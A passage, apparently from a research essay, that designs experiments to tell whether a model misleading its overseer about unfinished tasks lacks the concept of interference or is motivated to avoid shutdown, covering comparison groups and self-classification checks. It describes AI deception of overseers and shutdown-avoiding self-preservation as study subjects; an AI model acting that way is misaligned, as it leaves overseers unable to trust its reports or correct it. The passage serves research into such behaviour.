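The two models mislead the overseer equally often when their task is unfinished, so they would score the same on an ordinary safety test. The model that lacks the concept should also misclassify other agents' actions, and its mistakes should raise the chance of shutdown about as often as they lower it. The model that lacks the motive should classify those actions correctly, and its mistakes should mostly help it keep running.

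Real results would be harder to interpret, because explaining the concept also signals that the operator cares about it, which could lead the model to give it more weight. The researchers would need a comparison group that received an equally emphatic reminder about something else. A model might also recognise interference when asked about it but fail to apply the concept while writing a report. To detect this, the researchers could ask some models to classify their own reports just before sending them, and check whether the question alone changed what they sent.

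The work on the maths problems already contains parts of this design, since one group of researchers stated a priority and another explained how to comply. Repeating that work with reports to a human overseer would take more effort, because each trial needs a person who can be misled. It would also require an agreed answer for every case. If people can't agree whether the routine query is interference, sending it isn't evidence that a model lacks the concept or the motive.
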